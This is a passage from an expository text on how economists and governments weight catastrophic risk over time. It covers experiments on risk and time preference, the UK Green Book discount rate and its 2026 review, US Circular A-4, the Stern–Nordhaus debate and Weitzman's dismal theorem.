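In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) ran a more elaborate test with real money. They asked 80 undergraduates in San Diego to divide 100 tokens between a payment in one week and another four or eight weeks after that. A token was worth 20 cents at the later date and between 14 and 20 cents at the earlier one. Each student made 84 decisions across six combinations of payment probabilities. The experimenters sent every payment by cheque to the student's campus mailbox to make the dates equally convenient.

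Andreoni and Sprenger asked students to divide tokens between an earlier and a later payment. In one condition both payments were certain, and in another each had an independent 50% chance. Discounted expected utility, the standard theory, predicts the same division in both conditions, because halving both probabilities leaves their ratio unchanged. But 85% of the students departed from this prediction at least once, and those students did so in more than 80% of the relevant decisions. They also favoured a certain payment over a risky one more than the theory allows, even when the certain payment came later. When every payment was risky, the theory predicted their choices well. Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that people value certainty for its own sake, and that this can look like impatience.

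Three comments with the same main title as the original paper followed in 2015. Cheung (2015) found that the difference between certain and risky conditions disappeared when he used a price list, in which people choose one payment or the other instead of dividing tokens. The difference fell by half when a single lottery decided both payments. This suggests many students were hedging. When each payment depends on a separate lottery with a 50% chance of winning, splitting tokens between the two dates lowers the chance of winning nothing from 50% to 25%. Students put all their tokens on one date in 81% of decisions when payment was certain, but in only 26% when both payments had a 50% chance.

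Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015) showed that probability weighting can explain the results after all, if people apply the weights to their combined winnings rather than to each date separately. Miao and Zhong (2015) extended the experiment and found that people have separate attitudes to risk and to spreading money over time, rather than a special preference for certainty. Andreoni and Sprenger (2015) replied that the comments supported their main points: payment risk can create apparent present bias, and attitudes to risk are a poor guide to how people want to spread payments over time. A further comment, *Risk preferences may be time preferences*, argues that the original results fit the standard theory once analysts distinguish receiving money from spending it.

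The preference for certainty is therefore the least secure part of the original paper. The warning about payment risk has held up better, and it now has some support from experiments with work as well as money. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the consequence of the choice was certain.

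### How much impatience is distrust

Epper and Fehr-Duda (2024), in *Risk in Time*, turn this idea into a formal model. They assume that something may always go wrong before a future payment arrives, and that people distort the probability of its arrival just as they distort other probabilities. A constant hazard h gives a promised payment a chance e^(−ht) of surviving to year t. One of the weighting functions they use, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed, is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a). Substituting the survival chance for p gives the weight on a payment at time t:

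w = exp(−(ht)^a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary discounting at a constant rate h, because of the equivalence between hazards and discount rates described earlier. If a is below 1, the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. With a hazard of 1% a year and a at 0.5, a payment loses 9.5% of its value in the first year but only about 0.5% between years 100 and 101. Its weight after a century is 0.37, the same as under constant discounting, and after four centuries it is 0.14 instead of 0.02. Someone with this weighting function and no pure time preference looks very impatient about next year, yet gives the distant future more weight than constant discounting would.

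The model explains seven experimental regularities with one set of parameters, including present bias and the greater willingness to take risks further in the future. Epper and Fehr-Duda also report that people who say the future is more uncertain tend to make choices that imply a lower chance of payments surviving. But distorted probabilities are harder to infer from impatience. A correction to earlier work on this link, *Strotz meets Allais*, shows that impatience which declines with delay does not by itself imply the certainty effect.

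Distrust is also unlikely to explain all impatience. In a survey accompanying the San Diego experiment, all 80 students said they believed they would be paid, yet their choices implied discounting of about 30% a year. Even so, some of the impatience measured in private choices may already be an allowance for things going wrong. Analysts who infer time preference from those choices and then add an allowance for catastrophe may therefore count the hazard twice.

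### Rare events described and experienced

In the experiments above, participants read the probabilities. Barron and Erev (2003) instead had people learn by repeatedly choosing between two unmarked buttons and seeing what each press paid. These participants chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight.

Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) compared choices made after reading the odds with choices made after sampling outcomes. When people read that they could lose 3 points for sure or take a 10% chance of losing 32, 64% chose the sure loss. Only 28% did so when they had to discover the odds by sampling. They typically sampled about 15 times across the two options. Someone who tries a risky option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people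 and again found a gap between choices from description and choices from experience. Small samples were the largest cause, though some of the gap remained when the samples matched the true odds.

The same person may therefore overweight a catastrophe after reading about it and underweight it after decades without one. A long spell without a flood is weak evidence that a dike is safe, but it may well feel like strong evidence to someone living behind the dike. People surveyed after a widely reported flood would probably be willing to pay much more for dikes than people surveyed during a decade without floods, even if the probability of a flood had not changed.

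### Whose weights should a government use?

Cost-benefit analysis normally takes people's preferences as they are. If citizens would pay more to remove a 1% risk than to cut a 50% risk to 49%, one can argue that a government spending their money should do the same. An official who overrules them needs to explain why their attitude to risk is a mistake when their taste for parks or quiet streets is not. Some philosophers also defend risk-weighted theories of rational choice, under which departing from expected value need not be a mistake.

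The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) describes people's tendency, when an outcome provokes strong emotion, to react to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. Sunstein drew on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the risk was losing $20 instead, the answers were $1 and $18. Sunstein concluded that governments should generally inform frightened citizens rather than regulate tiny risks to match their fear. But he accepted that fear is itself a harm, and that reducing it can sometimes justify spending when information does not work.

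Sunstein has the better case on probabilities, mainly because the public's weights depend on how an analyst describes a risk. In the worked example at the start, the catastrophe has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year. If Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for losses held at such low probabilities, each year's risk would get a weight of 0.17%, or 8.7% in total over 50 years. The same danger would get a weight of only 2.5% if it were described as a single 0.5% risk over the whole period. A ministry could therefore more than triple the apparent danger by reporting it year by year, and few citizens would want public spending to depend on that. Tversky and Kahneman presented their theory as a description of how people choose, not a standard for how they should.

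Correcting the weights can justify either more or less spending. The programme in that example halves the yearly chance, and under the same function people would value it at about 13 times its expected value. People who ignore the risk would value it at zero. If citizens use the best available probability instead, they still have to decide how much they care about deaths, ruined cities and unequal exposure to danger.

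Distorted weights may still enter public analysis through the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose a worker demands extra pay for a job that adds a small risk to an existing 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death. If she reacts to the decision weight and an economist divides her extra pay by the true change in probability, the resulting VSL will be too high, by a factor of about 12 under the same function. That factor is no basis for adjusting official values, because it comes from extrapolating the function far beyond its data. If she has instead judged the job from years without an accident, she may underweight the danger, which would make the VSL too low. An analyst who added probability weights to a calculation that already uses the VSL could count the same distortion twice.

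### From small sums to catastrophes

The laboratory results cannot supply a discount rate for catastrophes. The longest delay in the San Diego experiment was nine weeks, and the implied interest rates ran as high as 2,117% a year. Students could in principle have chosen the later payments and used a credit card or savings to cover any immediate needs, so their choices about such sums may reveal little about their patience in general. If a government adopted the students' rate of 30% a year, it would value $1 billion of damage in 50 years at about $2,000 today.

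The probabilities in these experiments were also much higher than those of catastrophes. No payment in that experiment had less than a 40% chance, and the lowest probability in Tversky and Kahneman's was 1%, a hundred times the yearly risk in the worked example. Participants were also choosing small gains and losses for themselves. None had to decide how much risk other people should bear, or faced a loss that would leave nobody to compensate the victims.

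## Official discount rates in Britain and the United States

British officials set their discount rate using the Ramsey rule, and American officials base theirs mainly on what investors earn, rather than on choices people make in laboratory experiments. Both have had to decide whether to include the chance of a catastrophe in the rate. Britain included it as a flat 1% for more than twenty years.

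HM Treasury had used the discount rate for additional purposes before. It set its first standard rate in 1967 at 8% after inflation, roughly the return private companies expected from low-risk projects, and raised it to 10% in 1969. By 1980 officials thought 5% was right, but most departments used 7% to offset their tendency to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs. The extra two percentage points penalised slow projects more than quick ones, whether or not their sponsors were optimistic. HM Treasury dropped this addition in 1982.

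### Where the 1% came from

In 2003 HM Treasury adopted a discount rate of 3.5%, which lasted until autumn 2026. It was the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for "catastrophe risk", which officials labelled L. They defined this risk as the likelihood of an event so devastating that it would wipe out a project's returns or change them unpredictably, such as premature obsolescence, a natural disaster or a major war.

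The definition of L then changed, but its value stayed at 1%. By 2018 L was an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, plus a small premium because projects tend to deliver more when incomes are high. HM Treasury no longer mentioned obsolescence in its February 2026 guidance, and described the 1% as "the probability of catastrophic risk".

Freeman and Groom traced the figure to a footnote in the 2003 Green Book that cites four works. Three relied on personal death rates. One of these, Kula (1987), used the average British death rate for 1975, 1.18%, reasoning that people discount their later welfare by the chance that they will not be alive to enjoy it. Only Newbery (1992) tried to estimate the risk that humanity would end, and he also arrived at about 1% a year.

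The two numbers are close by coincidence. If 1% of the population dies each year and births make up the loss, just as many people will be using a new railway in a century, whereas a 1% annual risk of human extinction means a 63% chance that nobody will be using it. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with the same constant population and standard of living, except that everyone dies at 65 in the first and at 70 in the second. A discount rate based on death rates would give the future less weight in the first society only because its members replace each other sooner. A government that cares equally about whoever is alive has no reason to do that. Deaths that a project prevents still count, but as benefits of the project rather than as part of the discount rate.

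After removing personal mortality, Freeman and Groom found three different things left in L. The first is the risk that a project becomes obsolete, which belongs in the estimate of its benefits. If there is a one-in-five chance that a new scanner will be useless after ten years, its expected benefits from then on are a fifth lower, and the discount rate does not need to change. The second is the risk of a disaster that strikes the whole of society. This belongs in a rate common to all projects, but adding it may move the rate in the wrong direction. The third is the premium for projects that deliver most when people are well off, which depends on the project and so should be a separate item.

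That premium is small if the economy has only ordinary ups and downs. Freeman and Groom consider a project expected to yield £100 million in ten years, with a 95% chance of yielding between £50 million and £150 million. Even if its benefits rose and fell exactly in step with the economy, the premium would be at most 0.22%. An economist can justify a premium near 1% on these grounds only by including rare disasters.

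### Disasters that people survive, and extinction

If people expect to survive a disaster but to be much poorer afterwards, they have a reason to save now, because each pound will matter more to them later. This lowers the risk-free rate, the discount rate for a benefit that is certain to arrive. If they expect a disaster to kill everyone, they have no reason to save for the years after it, which raises the rate.

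Freeman and Groom illustrate the first case with a benefit ten years away. Without L or any risk of disaster, the risk-free rate is 2.46%, which is the Ramsey figure of 2.5% less a small allowance for ordinary swings in growth. People will normally be about a fifth richer in ten years, so an extra pound will add 0.82 times as much welfare as it does today. Now add a 2% chance that consumption falls by 50% over the decade. (They measure this as a logarithmic change, so the actual fall is 39%.) An extra pound would then add 1.65 times as much welfare as today. The average is

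0.98 × 0.82 + 0.02 × 1.65 = 0.84

and once pure time preference is included, the risk-free rate comes to 2.26%. If consumption actually halved, the rate would drop a little further, to 2.18%.

If the 2% chance is of extinction instead, the 1.65 becomes zero, because nobody is left to spend the pound, and the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points to 2.66%. The same chance of a disaster that people survive lowers the rate by 0.2 points. People generally survive natural disasters and wars, so HM Treasury probably should have lowered its rate to allow for them instead of raising it.

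The distinction can be hard to apply to published estimates. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had no better than an even chance of getting through the century without a serious setback. Freeman and Groom convert this into a yearly hazard of about 0.7% and compare it with estimates of extinction risk. But people can survive a serious setback, in which case his estimate would support a lower discount rate.

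A disaster can also make some projects less valuable and others more valuable. Freeman and Groom compare two projects, each expected to yield £100 million in ten years if there is no disaster. If there is one, the first loses £200 million because it has high fixed costs and few users, while the second yields £500 million because it protects people.

| | Pays off in good times | Pays off in bad times |
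|---|---|---|
| Benefit if there is no disaster (98%) | £100 million | £100 million |
| Benefit if there is a disaster (2%) | −£200 million | £500 million |
| Expected benefit | £94 million | £108 million |
| Risk-free rate | 2.26% | 2.26% |
| Risk premium | 0.75% | −0.61% |
| Discount rate | 3.01% | 1.65% |
| Present value | £70 million | £92 million |

Half of the £22 million difference in present value comes from the expected benefits and half from the risk premium. An analyst who used the lower discount rate but left the disaster out of the expected benefits would miss much of the second project's value. The probability of the disaster has to be included in both the expected benefits and the discount rate, because the rate only accounts for how much people will need the money when it arrives.

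These results depend on the assumed probability and size of the loss, and on how long it lasts. Covid caused a severe but brief fall in consumption. A shock like that affects the value of only a few years' benefits, while a permanent loss affects the value of all later benefits. Past growth rates may not help much, because a country that happened to avoid disaster in the years covered by the data will look safer than it was.

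### The 2026 recommendations

Freeman and Groom recommended new values for the Ramsey rule. They kept pure time preference at 0.5%, lowered growth from 2% to 1.5%, and raised η, which scales the growth term, from 1 to 1.25, giving a discount rate of 2.375%. They then subtracted 0.5 percentage points for rare disasters that people survive, which left 1.875%, and rounded this up to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' rules.

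For most projects they added a risk premium of 1%, for a total of 3%. They kept the premium's name, L, and its value, but it now compensates for most public projects delivering more in good times. The 1% is a compromise between the roughly 0.5% that their welfare model supports and the 1.9% that market returns suggest.

They recommended a premium of −0.5% for "social insurance" projects, which protect society against severe shocks and are most useful when the economy is collapsing. This gives a total discount rate of 1.5%. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. HM Treasury would have to approve each case. Protection against a local disaster might not qualify, for the reason given earlier in the example of a single flooded polder.

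All the rates fall after year 30 and again after year 75. The old schedule went from 3.5% to 3% and then 2.5%. The recommended standard rate goes from 3% to 2.5% and then 2.25%, and the social insurance rate from 1.5% to 1% and then 0.75%. The table shows what £1 billion of future benefit is worth today under each schedule.

| Schedule | £1 billion in year 30 | £1 billion in year 100 |
|---|---|---|
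| Old standard rate, starting at 3.5% | £356 million | £51 million |
| New standard rate, starting at 3% | £412 million | £78 million |
| Social insurance rate, starting at 1.5% | £640 million | £339 million |

The 50-year programme in the first worked example, which prevents 50 expected deaths a year, would be worth $11.8 billion on the old British schedule and $13.0 billion on the new standard one. Classifying it as social insurance would raise that second figure by a little over a third, to $17.8 billion.

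Freeman and Groom wrote as independent reviewers, so HM Treasury was free to reject their advice. It published its response on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported in November that ministers had accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the standard rate from 3.5% to 3% in the Budget, and the government will review the rate every five years. The 1.5% social insurance rate was a separate recommendation, and ministers did not commit to it by accepting the 3% rate.

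The 1.5% social insurance rate could also be confused with the 1.5% rate that HM Treasury already used for health. The social insurance rate is 2% minus 0.5% and applies to money. The health rate was pure time preference plus the old L, with no growth term, and it applied to years of healthy life. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate health rate. Analysts would instead convert each year's health benefits into money, at a price that might rise by about 2% a year, and then discount them like any other benefit.

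Analysts need to be careful when they combine that change with the social insurance rate. If the price of a life rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 1.5%, a life saved in 30 years counts for 16% more than a life saved today. This extra weight may not be justified for lives saved in a disaster, because people who are 39% poorer will probably pay less for their own safety. If they pay 39% less, and each pound is worth 1.65 times as much to them, the two effects cancel, and saving a life adds the same welfare with or without the disaster. In that case, an analyst who values lives at the normal price and then applies the lower rate would overstate the benefit. The lower rate is easier to justify for the jobs and incomes that a pandemic programme protects than for the lives it saves.

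### Does the risk of extinction justify impatience?

Freeman and Groom chose to leave extinction risk out of the discount rate. They accept that a constant hazard that no policy can change could be included as a separate allowance for survival, but they think its size is deeply uncertain. The size matters a good deal over long periods. The Stern Review on climate change assumed a hazard of 0.1% a year, which gives a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, whereas 1% a year gives 63%.

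The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the discount rate must include extinction risk. Like Freeman and Groom, they treat personal death differently, because people can partly or fully offset it by having children who outlive them, whereas no descendants survive extinction. They conclude that extinction risk makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction. In their view, this could help explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

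The argument works well for risks that nobody can change. A new hospital does not change the chance of extinction, so analysts can use the hazard equivalence described earlier to give its later benefits less weight.

A project that reduces the hazard is different, because the reduction in risk belongs in the benefits and the discount rate should include only the risk that remains. Suppose welfare is the same every year, extinction has a value of zero and pure time preference is 0.5% a year. With a yearly hazard h, the future is worth 1/(0.005 + h) years of present welfare. That is 67 years at a hazard of 1% and 200 years at zero, so eliminating a 1% hazard would be worth 133 years. An analyst who counted the extra years of survival but still discounted them for the hazard the project had removed would get only 27 years, a fifth of the correct answer.

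Growiec and Prettner's paradox partly survives this correction. In the same model, permanently cutting the yearly hazard by 0.05 percentage points is worth 15 years of welfare if the hazard starts at 0.1%, but only 2.3 years if it starts at 1%. At the higher hazard, some other disaster will probably cut the future short anyway, so prevention saves less. But halving the hazard is worth 15 years in the safer world and 33 in the more dangerous one. Whether greater danger weakens the case for prevention therefore depends on what share of the danger a programme can remove.

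This also suggests why private impatience is a poor guide for governments. One person can do almost nothing about the risk of extinction, so it makes sense for her to treat it as fixed when deciding how much to save. Governments may be able to reduce that risk, alone or together, but if they copied her discount rate they would be treating it as fixed.

### Why discount rates decline

In 2003 Britain became the first country to use lower official discount rates for more distant years. The main argument for doing so is based on uncertainty about the rate. Freeman and Groom give the example of a rate that will be either 3% or 1% forever, with equal probability. At 3%, £1 billion due in 100 years is worth £50 million today, and at 1% it is worth £368 million. The average is £209 million, equivalent to using a constant rate of 1.57%. Over longer periods the 3% case adds almost nothing to the average,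 so the equivalent rate falls towards 1%. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998).

Christian Gollier (2004) showed that a different average gives the opposite result. An analyst can average what money invested today would grow to, instead of averaging the present value of the future benefit. Over 100 years, £1 grows to £20.09 at 3% and £2.72 at 1%. The average is £11.40, equivalent to a constant rate of 2.43%, and over longer periods this rate rises towards 3%.

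| Years ahead | Rate from averaging present values | Rate from averaging future values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95% | 2.05% |
| 50 | 1.76% | 2.24% |
| 100 | 1.57% | 2.43% |
| 1,000 | 1.07% | 2.93% |

Whether we average present values or future values can reverse a decision. Suppose a project costs £100 million now and will prevent £1 billion of damage in 100 years. If we average present values, the benefit is worth £209 million today, so the project passes. If we average future values, investing the £100 million instead would yield £1.14 billion on average, which is more than the damage prevented, so the project fails.

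Both methods average sums of money without accounting for how much people will need them. If the Ramsey rule holds and η is 1, people in the 3% world will be about seven times as rich after a century as people in the 1% world, and will get about a seventh as much welfare from an extra pound. The large investment returns that raise Gollier's average therefore go to the people who need them least. When returns are weighted for this, the £100 million grows to the equivalent of £479 million, well short of £1 billion, so the project passes under both methods. In *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010), Gollier and Weitzman showed that the two approaches agree once analysts make this kind of adjustment, and that the rate for the distant future should decline towards its lowest possible value.

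The decline depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If each year's rate were drawn independently, high and low years would mostly cancel out over a century and the discount rate would hardly fall. British consumption growth from 1948 to 2024 looks more like this, with a year-to-year correlation of only 0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. HM Treasury's original schedule relied on American interest rates from 1798 to 1999, even though the British government derives its rate from the welfare of British consumers.

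Freeman and Groom re-estimated the decline in the discount rate from British consumption between 1830 and 2025. Ordinary fluctuations justified almost no decline, but the possibility of a long era of slow growth justified a fall of 0.75 percentage points over a century. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to slow from 1.5% to 1% over that time. They recommend against setting an official rate beyond 125 years, because small errors compound until they dominate the result. For nuclear waste and similar projects, they want analysts to estimate directly how each option would affect people's welfare.

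Some economists defend a declining rate on ethical grounds, arguing that a generation may discount its own later welfare but not that of its descendants. Freeman and Groom show that this can lead a government to make plans that its successors would want to reverse. Suppose pure time preference is 0.5% for 30 years and zero after that, and the growth term is always 2%. One project pays £100 in 40 years, and another with the same cost pays £125 in 50 years. Today the later payment is worth slightly more, £39.58 compared with £38.67. In 30 years a new generation will apply its own 0.5% to the next 30 years, and will value the later payment at about £76 and the earlier one at about £78. It would prefer the project that its predecessors rejected, even though only time has passed. Declining rates that reflect uncertain growth can avoid this, because any later change of plan would come from learning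 how fast the economy was growing.

### Circular A-4 in the United States

American agencies analyse regulations under *Circular A-4*, guidance issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the President's office. In 1996 OMB told them to use a discount rate of 7%, its estimate of the average pre-tax return on private investment, and not to adjust the rate for uncertainty about costs or benefits. Agencies had to consult OMB before doing special analyses of effects on later generations.

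OMB's 2003 guidance added a second discount rate. Analysts had to report results at both 7%, the rate for rules that mainly displace private investment, and 3%, the rate for rules that mainly reduce consumption. The 3% was the average return on long-term government debt over the previous thirty years, after inflation. OMB considered rates that decline over time, but it only gave analysts the option of adding a sensitivity analysis with a lower rate for rules that affect later generations.

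OMB required a formal probability analysis of uncertain outcomes for rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more. If scientists disagreed too much to supply probabilities, analysts could present separate scenarios instead. Otherwise, OMB generally told them to report expected values and assume that society is neutral towards risk. Under that assumption, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths counts the same as 100 certain deaths, and protection that helps when people are poor gets no extra weight.

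In 2023 OMB abandoned the 7% rate and lowered the other to 2%, mostly by applying the same method to more recent bond yields. It also published a schedule of declining rates. To handle risk, it preferred to convert an uncertain benefit into a certainty equivalent, the certain benefit that would be just as good, and then discount that at the risk-free rate. In the British example above, the project that pays off in good times has an expected benefit of £94 million and a certainty equivalent of £87 million, while the one that pays off in bad times has an expected benefit of £108 million and a certainty equivalent of £115 million. Discounting the certainty equivalents at 2.26% gives the same present values as before, £70 million and £92 million. Agencies could adjust the discount rate instead. *Circular A-94*, the companion guidance on federal spending, set an average risk premium of 1.1%, for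 a total rate of 3.1%, close to the new British rate.

After returning to office in January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 text.

| Version | Discount rate | Uncertain outcomes | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7% | No adjustment of the rate for risk | Consult OMB before any special analysis |
| 2003, restored in 2025 | 3% and 7% | Probabilities for the largest rules, and expected values with neutrality towards risk | Lower rate as an optional extra test |
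| 2023 | 2%, declining | Certainty equivalents preferred, risk-adjusted rate allowed | Declining schedule |

Freeman and Groom point out that the restored rates use data from before 1975 and none from after 2003. The 7% rate has a further problem when applied to protection against catastrophe. OMB attributes the gap between 3% and 7% mainly to taxes and other distortions, but private investors also demand a higher return because their assets lose value in bad times. A pandemic stockpile is most valuable in bad times, so discounting its benefits at 7% lowers its estimated value because of a risk that it helps to reduce. The rate makes sense as a measure of what the country gives up when the cost of a rule displaces private investment, but analysts can count that loss as a cost without discounting the benefits at 7%.

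The $10 billion programme in the first worked example passes at the 2% rate of 2023. Under the restored text, an agency would report conflicting results, because the programme passes at 3%, with benefits worth $12.9 billion, but fails at 7%.

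## Climate change and the dispute over extreme outcomes

Carbon dioxide emitted this year will still be warming the planet centuries from now, and nobody knows how much damage the warming will do. Analysts who compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage avoided have to weight that damage by when it would happen and how likely it is. After a British government review in 2006, economists argued first about the discount rate, and then about whether a small chance of extreme warming could be so important that the rate hardly matters.

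### Stern and Nordhaus on the discount rate

The *Stern Review* (2006), a British review led by the economist Nicholas Stern, estimated that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of the world's consumption every year, now and forever. It estimated that avoiding the worst of this harm would cost about 1% of output a year. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the first models to link the climate and the economy, thought governments should begin with modest emissions cuts and deepen them over several decades.

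Both men used the Ramsey rule. Stern set pure time preference at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at about 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus wanted his model to match what investors earn, so he set pure time preference at 1.5% and η at 2. With growth of about 2%, that gives a rate of 5.5%. The table replaces Nordhaus's values with Stern's one at a time.

| Values used | Discount rate | $1 billion of damage in 100 years, valued today |
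|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's | 5.5% | $4.7 million |
| With Stern's pure time preference | 4.1% | $18 million |
| And Stern's η | 2.1% | $125 million |
| And Stern's growth | 1.4% | $249 million |

The whole change multiplies the value of the damage by 53. Most of the moral argument was about pure time preference, but when the changes are made in this order, it accounts for a little under a fourfold increase and η accounts for a sevenfold one.

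In his 2007 review of Stern's report, Nordhaus put Stern's pure time preference and η into his own model, and the best carbon tax for 2015 rose from about $35 per ton of carbon to about $360. When he kept pure time preference at 0.1% but raised η to 3, so that the model matched market returns again, the tax fell back to about $36. Within his model, the discount rate explains almost the whole disagreement about policy. Stern's team, however, reached its upper estimate of a 20% loss by adding harm to health and nature, stronger climate feedbacks and extra weight for poor countries, none of which involves the discount rate.

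Nordhaus defends market rates on the grounds that governments have other ways to help later generations. If investments in factories or schools return 5.5% a year, a government that spends the money on emission cuts returning 1.4% leaves later generations poorer than they could have been. Parfit criticised this argument about compensation, and his reply applies here too. The argument works only if somebody makes the other investment and the people harmed by warming receive the proceeds.

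The economist Partha Dasgupta objected to Stern's η instead. In a simple economy without technical progress, where capital earns a return r, the Ramsey rule implies that people should save this share of their output:

saving rate = (r − δ)/(ηr)

With a return of 4%, Stern's values imply saving 97.5% of output, which no society has come close to doing. Raising η to 3 lowers the share to 32.5%. Technical progress would reduce both figures, because later people would be richer anyway, but Dasgupta was right that an analyst who gives later generations nearly equal weight should carefully examine how much they would gain from an extra pound compared with people today.

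### What Stern's 0.1% assumes

Stern rejected impatience as a reason to discount future welfare. He discounted it by 0.1% a year only to account for the yearly chance that something such as a meteorite or a nuclear war ends humanity. Some critics found the resulting risk of extinction, about 10% in a century, implausibly high.

The assumption of a constant hazard matters more over longer periods. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 45% chance of lasting 800 years and a 1-in-22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Long survival is far more likely if the hazard might be much lower than 0.1% or might fall over time, because most scenarios in which humanity lasts that long are ones with a low hazard.

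The shortcut is also valid only for risks that climate policy cannot change. If warming might end civilisation or make nuclear war more likely, analysts have to count that part of the risk as damage that emission cuts reduce.

With η at 1, losing 5% of consumption reduces welfare by the same amount however rich people are. Growth is then no reason to discount such a loss, which leaves the extinction hazard as the only reason. About 45% of the total weight in Stern's calculation therefore falls on years more than 800 years away. Nordhaus calculated that more than half of Stern's damages "now and forever" would occur after 2800. Nobody can forecast the economy that far ahead, which seriously weakens the estimate, whatever one thinks of the ethics.

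In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was also sceptical of such a low rate, but he argued that economists were much less sure of the right rate for climate change than they usually admitted. Two years later he argued that uncertainty about the climate could matter more than the rate.

### How much the planet might warm

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C. It could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at roughly 15%.

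Many curves fit those figures. The table compares three, each with an even chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C.

| Shape of the curve | More than 4.5°C | More than 7°C | More than 10°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (thin tail) | 15% | 0.3% | 0.00007% |
| Lognormal | 15% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Power law (fat tail) | 15% | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The curves match over the range of warming that scientists can study, but differ by a factor of about 20,000 at 10°C. Van Dantzig faced the same difficulty when he extrapolated from tide measurements to floods nobody had seen, but he had fifty years of local data.

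Weitzman averaged the upper ends of 22 published studies and put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 7°C at about 5%, and above 10°C at about 1%. He then allowed for warming that releases more greenhouse gas from thawing soils. Climate scientists write sensitivity as 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures how strongly feedbacks amplify the initial 1.2°C of warming. Research by Margaret Torn and John Harte suggested adding 0.067 to g. At a sensitivity of 7°C, g is about 0.83, and the addition brings it to nearly 0.9. This raises the warming from 7°C to 11.5°C, and the same addition raises 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded these down to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries. He called the numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and part of his argument was that nobody could do much better.

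Scientists have since narrowed the range. In 2021 the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2°C and 5°C, which lowers the value it has about a 5% chance of exceeding from 7°C to 5°C. Repeating the feedback calculation with 5°C gives about 7°C of warming instead of 11.5°C. That weakens his numerical example considerably, but the shape of the probability curve above 5°C remains uncertain because there is still little evidence about it.

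### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's model has two dates, today and roughly two centuries from now. Today's consumption is 1 and later consumption, after climate damage, is C. He asks how much people today would give up for one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive at the later date. The answer is the average welfare value of that unit, multiplied by a discount factor β for pure time preference:

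value today of one sure future unit = β × average of C^(−η)

If η is 2 and people's consumption doubles, an extra unit of consumption is worth a quarter as much to them as it is today. If their consumption halves, the extra unit is worth four times as much, and if it falls to 1% of today's level, 10,000 times as much. The value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Next he needs a forecast of consumption. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal curve with a known average and a known standard deviation s. The value of the extra unit is then finite, and it includes the factor exp(η²s²/2), which is exp(2s²) when η is 2. Most economic work on risk treats s as known in this way. For the climate, however, researchers have to estimate s from a limited number of studies, and they can never quite rule out a large value. The theorem depends on how quickly large values of s become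 unlikely. Weitzman shows that their likelihood falls only as a power of s, with an exponent n + k, where n is the number of observations and k reflects what people knew beforehand. The table takes n + k as 10.

| s | Value of the extra unit, exp(2s²) | Relative likelihood of s | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2,981 | 1 in 1,024 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 66 million | 1 in 59,049 | 1,112 |
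| 4 | 79 trillion | 1 in 1,048,576 | 75 million |

The average is the sum of the products over every possible s. The products fall at first but then grow without limit, so the average is infinite. When η is above 1, expected welfare also falls without limit, so economists speak of an infinite expected loss. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

More evidence does not remove the problem. With n + k at 100, the product is negligible at an s of 4, but it exceeds 10^17 by the time s reaches 12. Discounting does not remove the problem either. At 7% a year, a loss 200 years away has a weight of about 1 in 750,000, which would make almost any finite loss look small. But an infinite loss multiplied by 1 in 750,000, or by any other positive number, is still infinite. On these assumptions, Stern and Nordhaus would get the same answer whatever discount rates they chose.

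Weitzman gives every value of s a probability and updates it from evidence in the standard way. His theorem therefore does not depend on deep uncertainty, the situation described earlier in which probabilities are unavailable. An official who assigns a probability to every possible outcome can still calculate an infinite expected loss.

### How the answer depends on the cap

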